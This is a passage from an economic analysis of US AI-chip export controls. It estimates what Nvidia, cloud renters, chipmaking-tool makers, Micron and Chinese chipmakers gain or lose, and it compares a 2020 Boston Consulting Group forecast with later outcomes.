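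Whether enforcement matters more than licensed sales depends on offshore demand. The 1 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress estimate equal about 440,000 Blackwell chips, worth roughly $15 billion at $35,000 each. If a year's offshore demand were only that large and no chips had other buyers, licensed sales would matter slightly more, because Nvidia would gain $12.6 billion when they resumed and $10.5 billion under weak enforcement.

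Enforcement will depend partly on Nvidia. Before the rule appeared, the company had reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale would have failed that test because it received 73% of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary.

On November 30 Nvidia adopted the remote-access rules for its sales worldwide. Smaller AI cloud companies based outside the United States must now run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies where chips are, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Puts Export Compliance at the Heart of Its Global Sales Model* (2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026. Location checks can detect that a server has moved to Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese customer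 is renting one in Malaysia.

Licences for five countries would also miss much of the diversion if, as Nanos and colleagues believe, the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China.

The formula leaves out products that Nvidia can sell in China without a licence. Fortune (2025) reported that customers billed in China paid Nvidia $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, when it sold no H20s there. That total included products other than data-centre chips, but it exceeded Nvidia's licensed sales in any quarter since. The RTX PRO 5500 cards that Nvidia may deliver to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could add between $3.4 billion and $6.8 billion, or a third to 70% of a year's licensed sales at the autumn rate.

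### How much cloud rent could move

Cloud companies have less rental revenue at stake than Nvidia has in chip sales. At the roughly $3 an hour that Tencent appears to pay for a Blackwell chip, renting out 440,000 chips would bring in about $11.6 billion a year. That is under 2% of annual worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, which reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

American cloud companies could gain some of this rent. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, emphasises that they are exempt from the five new country licences, and Chinese companies may still rent in the United States. If half of the $11.6 billion moved from Asian and European providers to these companies, they would gain almost $6 billion a year.

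Oracle has the most to lose of the American companies. Its lease to Tencent could be worth $2.6 billion a year, and the lease may need a licence to continue. Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud capacity was sold out, so Oracle could probably find new tenants, but it might get a lower price because a five-year contract for 100,000 chips is easier to finance than many small ones.

### Toolmakers and memory makers

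American companies that make chipmaking equipment depend on China much more than Nvidia now does. Applied Materials and Lam Research sell machines that add thin layers of material to silicon wafers and etch patterns into them. KLA sells machines that inspect the wafers for defects. Their annual reports give China's share of revenue, which includes sales to foreign-owned factories there:

| Company | China's share, fiscal 2024 | China's share, fiscal 2025 | Approximate Chinese revenue, fiscal 2025 |
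|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% | $8.5 billion |
| Lam Research | 42% | 34% | $6.3 billion |
| KLA | 43% | 33% | $4.0 billion |

The three companies together earned almost $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, more than the $17.1 billion that Nvidia reported there for its own fiscal 2025. Their shares fell partly because Chinese factories had bought unusually heavily in 2023 and 2024, ahead of expected restrictions.

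Companies that sell chipmaking equipment can gain when a Chinese buyer replaces an Nvidia chip with a Huawei one. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but Huawei relies increasingly on Chinese factories, which need more equipment to produce the same amount of computing. Suppose a workload needs 1,000 Nvidia chips or 3,000 Huawei Ascends, in line with DeepSeek's measurements. If 90% of the Nvidia chips on a wafer work and 60% of the Ascends do, the factories have to make about 1,100 Nvidia chips or 5,000 Ascends.

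Each chip also takes more steps to make in China. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which can print very fine patterns in a single exposure. They have to make these patterns with several exposures on older machines, depositing and etching material in between. Each extra exposure requires more deposition and etching, which Applied's and Lam's tools do, and more inspection, which KLA's machines do.

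American law limits how much of this business the toolmakers can win. Since October 2022 they have needed licences to equip China's most advanced logic factories, which can make accelerators. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the Entity List since December 2020. Most of the toolmakers' Chinese sales therefore go to factories that make older types of chip or memory. They benefit from the government's overall drive for self-sufficiency, but only indirectly from the production of Ascend chips.

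The gain may also be temporary. Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC are competing for the same orders, and Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. American toolmakers could still sell more in China while losing market share, but only if total spending rose fast enough. The MATCH Act would add American restrictions on those sales.

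The position of Micron, the largest American memory maker, is closer to Nvidia's. Reuters reported in October 2025 that mainland China had provided 12% of Micron's revenue in its last business year. In May 2023 Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and Micron said that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. The restriction came during a glut, so Micron had no buyers waiting elsewhere for the chips it could not sell in China. Its worldwide revenue fell by half that financial year, mainly because memory prices had collapsed.

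In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling server memory to data centres in China. In August 2026 Nvidia warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026), so Micron can now sell elsewhere the memory it might once have sold to Chinese data centres. If the shortage of AI chips ended, Nvidia could be in the position Micron was in during 2023.

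### What Chinese chipmakers earn

The accounts of Chinese companies give some idea of how much of Nvidia's lost business they have taken:

| Company | Main business | Period | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI accelerators | January to September 2025 | 4.6 billion yuan | 2,386% |
| Hygon | Server processors and accelerators | January to September 2025 | 9.5 billion yuan | 55% |
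| SMIC | Making chips for other companies | 2025 | $9.3 billion | 16% |

Cambricon's growth rate is so high mainly because it had sold so little the year before. Its revenue for those nine months was about $650 million, roughly what Nvidia earned in half a day in the autumn of 2026. Cambricon has kept growing, and IDC counted about 100,000 of its cards in the first half of 2026, compared with 116,000 in all of 2025. SMIC grows more slowly because most of the chips it makes are unrelated to AI.

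At the same pace for a full year, Cambricon and Hygon would have earned about $2.6 billion in 2025. Huawei's AI chips brought in about $7.5 billion, so the three together earned roughly $10 billion, a fifth of the $50 billion that Huang believed Nvidia could have earned. The total includes Hygon's ordinary server processors, which inflate it, but leaves out Alibaba's and Baidu's chip units. Chinese chipmakers evidently did not collect most of the $50 billion. Some of it still went to Nvidia through other products, chips rented abroad and diversion, and some customers went without. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, to $12 billion, which would still leave a wide gap.

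### Boston Consulting Group's forecast from 2020

In March 2020 Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, published a much gloomier forecast for the whole American chip industry, *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership*. Its starting point was 2018, when American companies had revenue of $226 billion and 48% of world semiconductor sales. It considered two policies over three to five years:

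| Policy | Expected loss of revenue | Expected loss of world market share | Implied revenue, from the 2018 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the restrictions of early 2020 | 16% | 8 percentage points | $190 billion |
| Ban all chip sales to Chinese customers | 37% | 18 percentage points | $142 billion |

Boston Consulting Group expected American companies to earn less, spend less on research, fall behind technically, and then lose customers outside China too.

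Washington tightened its restrictions well beyond those of early 2020 but never banned all sales to China. American companies still had about half of world chip sales in 2024, or roughly $315 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia alone reported revenue of $215.9 billion in the financial year to January 2026, nearly as much as the entire American industry in 2018. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia sells complete servers as well as chips. Nvidia did not have to cut spending either. Its operating expenses rose by 55% in the year to July 2026, while its licensed sales in China were close to zero.

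The 2020 forecast missed mainly because it did not anticipate the demand for AI chips that followed ChatGPT. American companies' total sales grew, but they may still have earned less than they would have without the restrictions. Events came closer to the consultants' expectations where there was no such boom. The American suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied lost Chinese customers and had not found enough new ones to replace them within three years.
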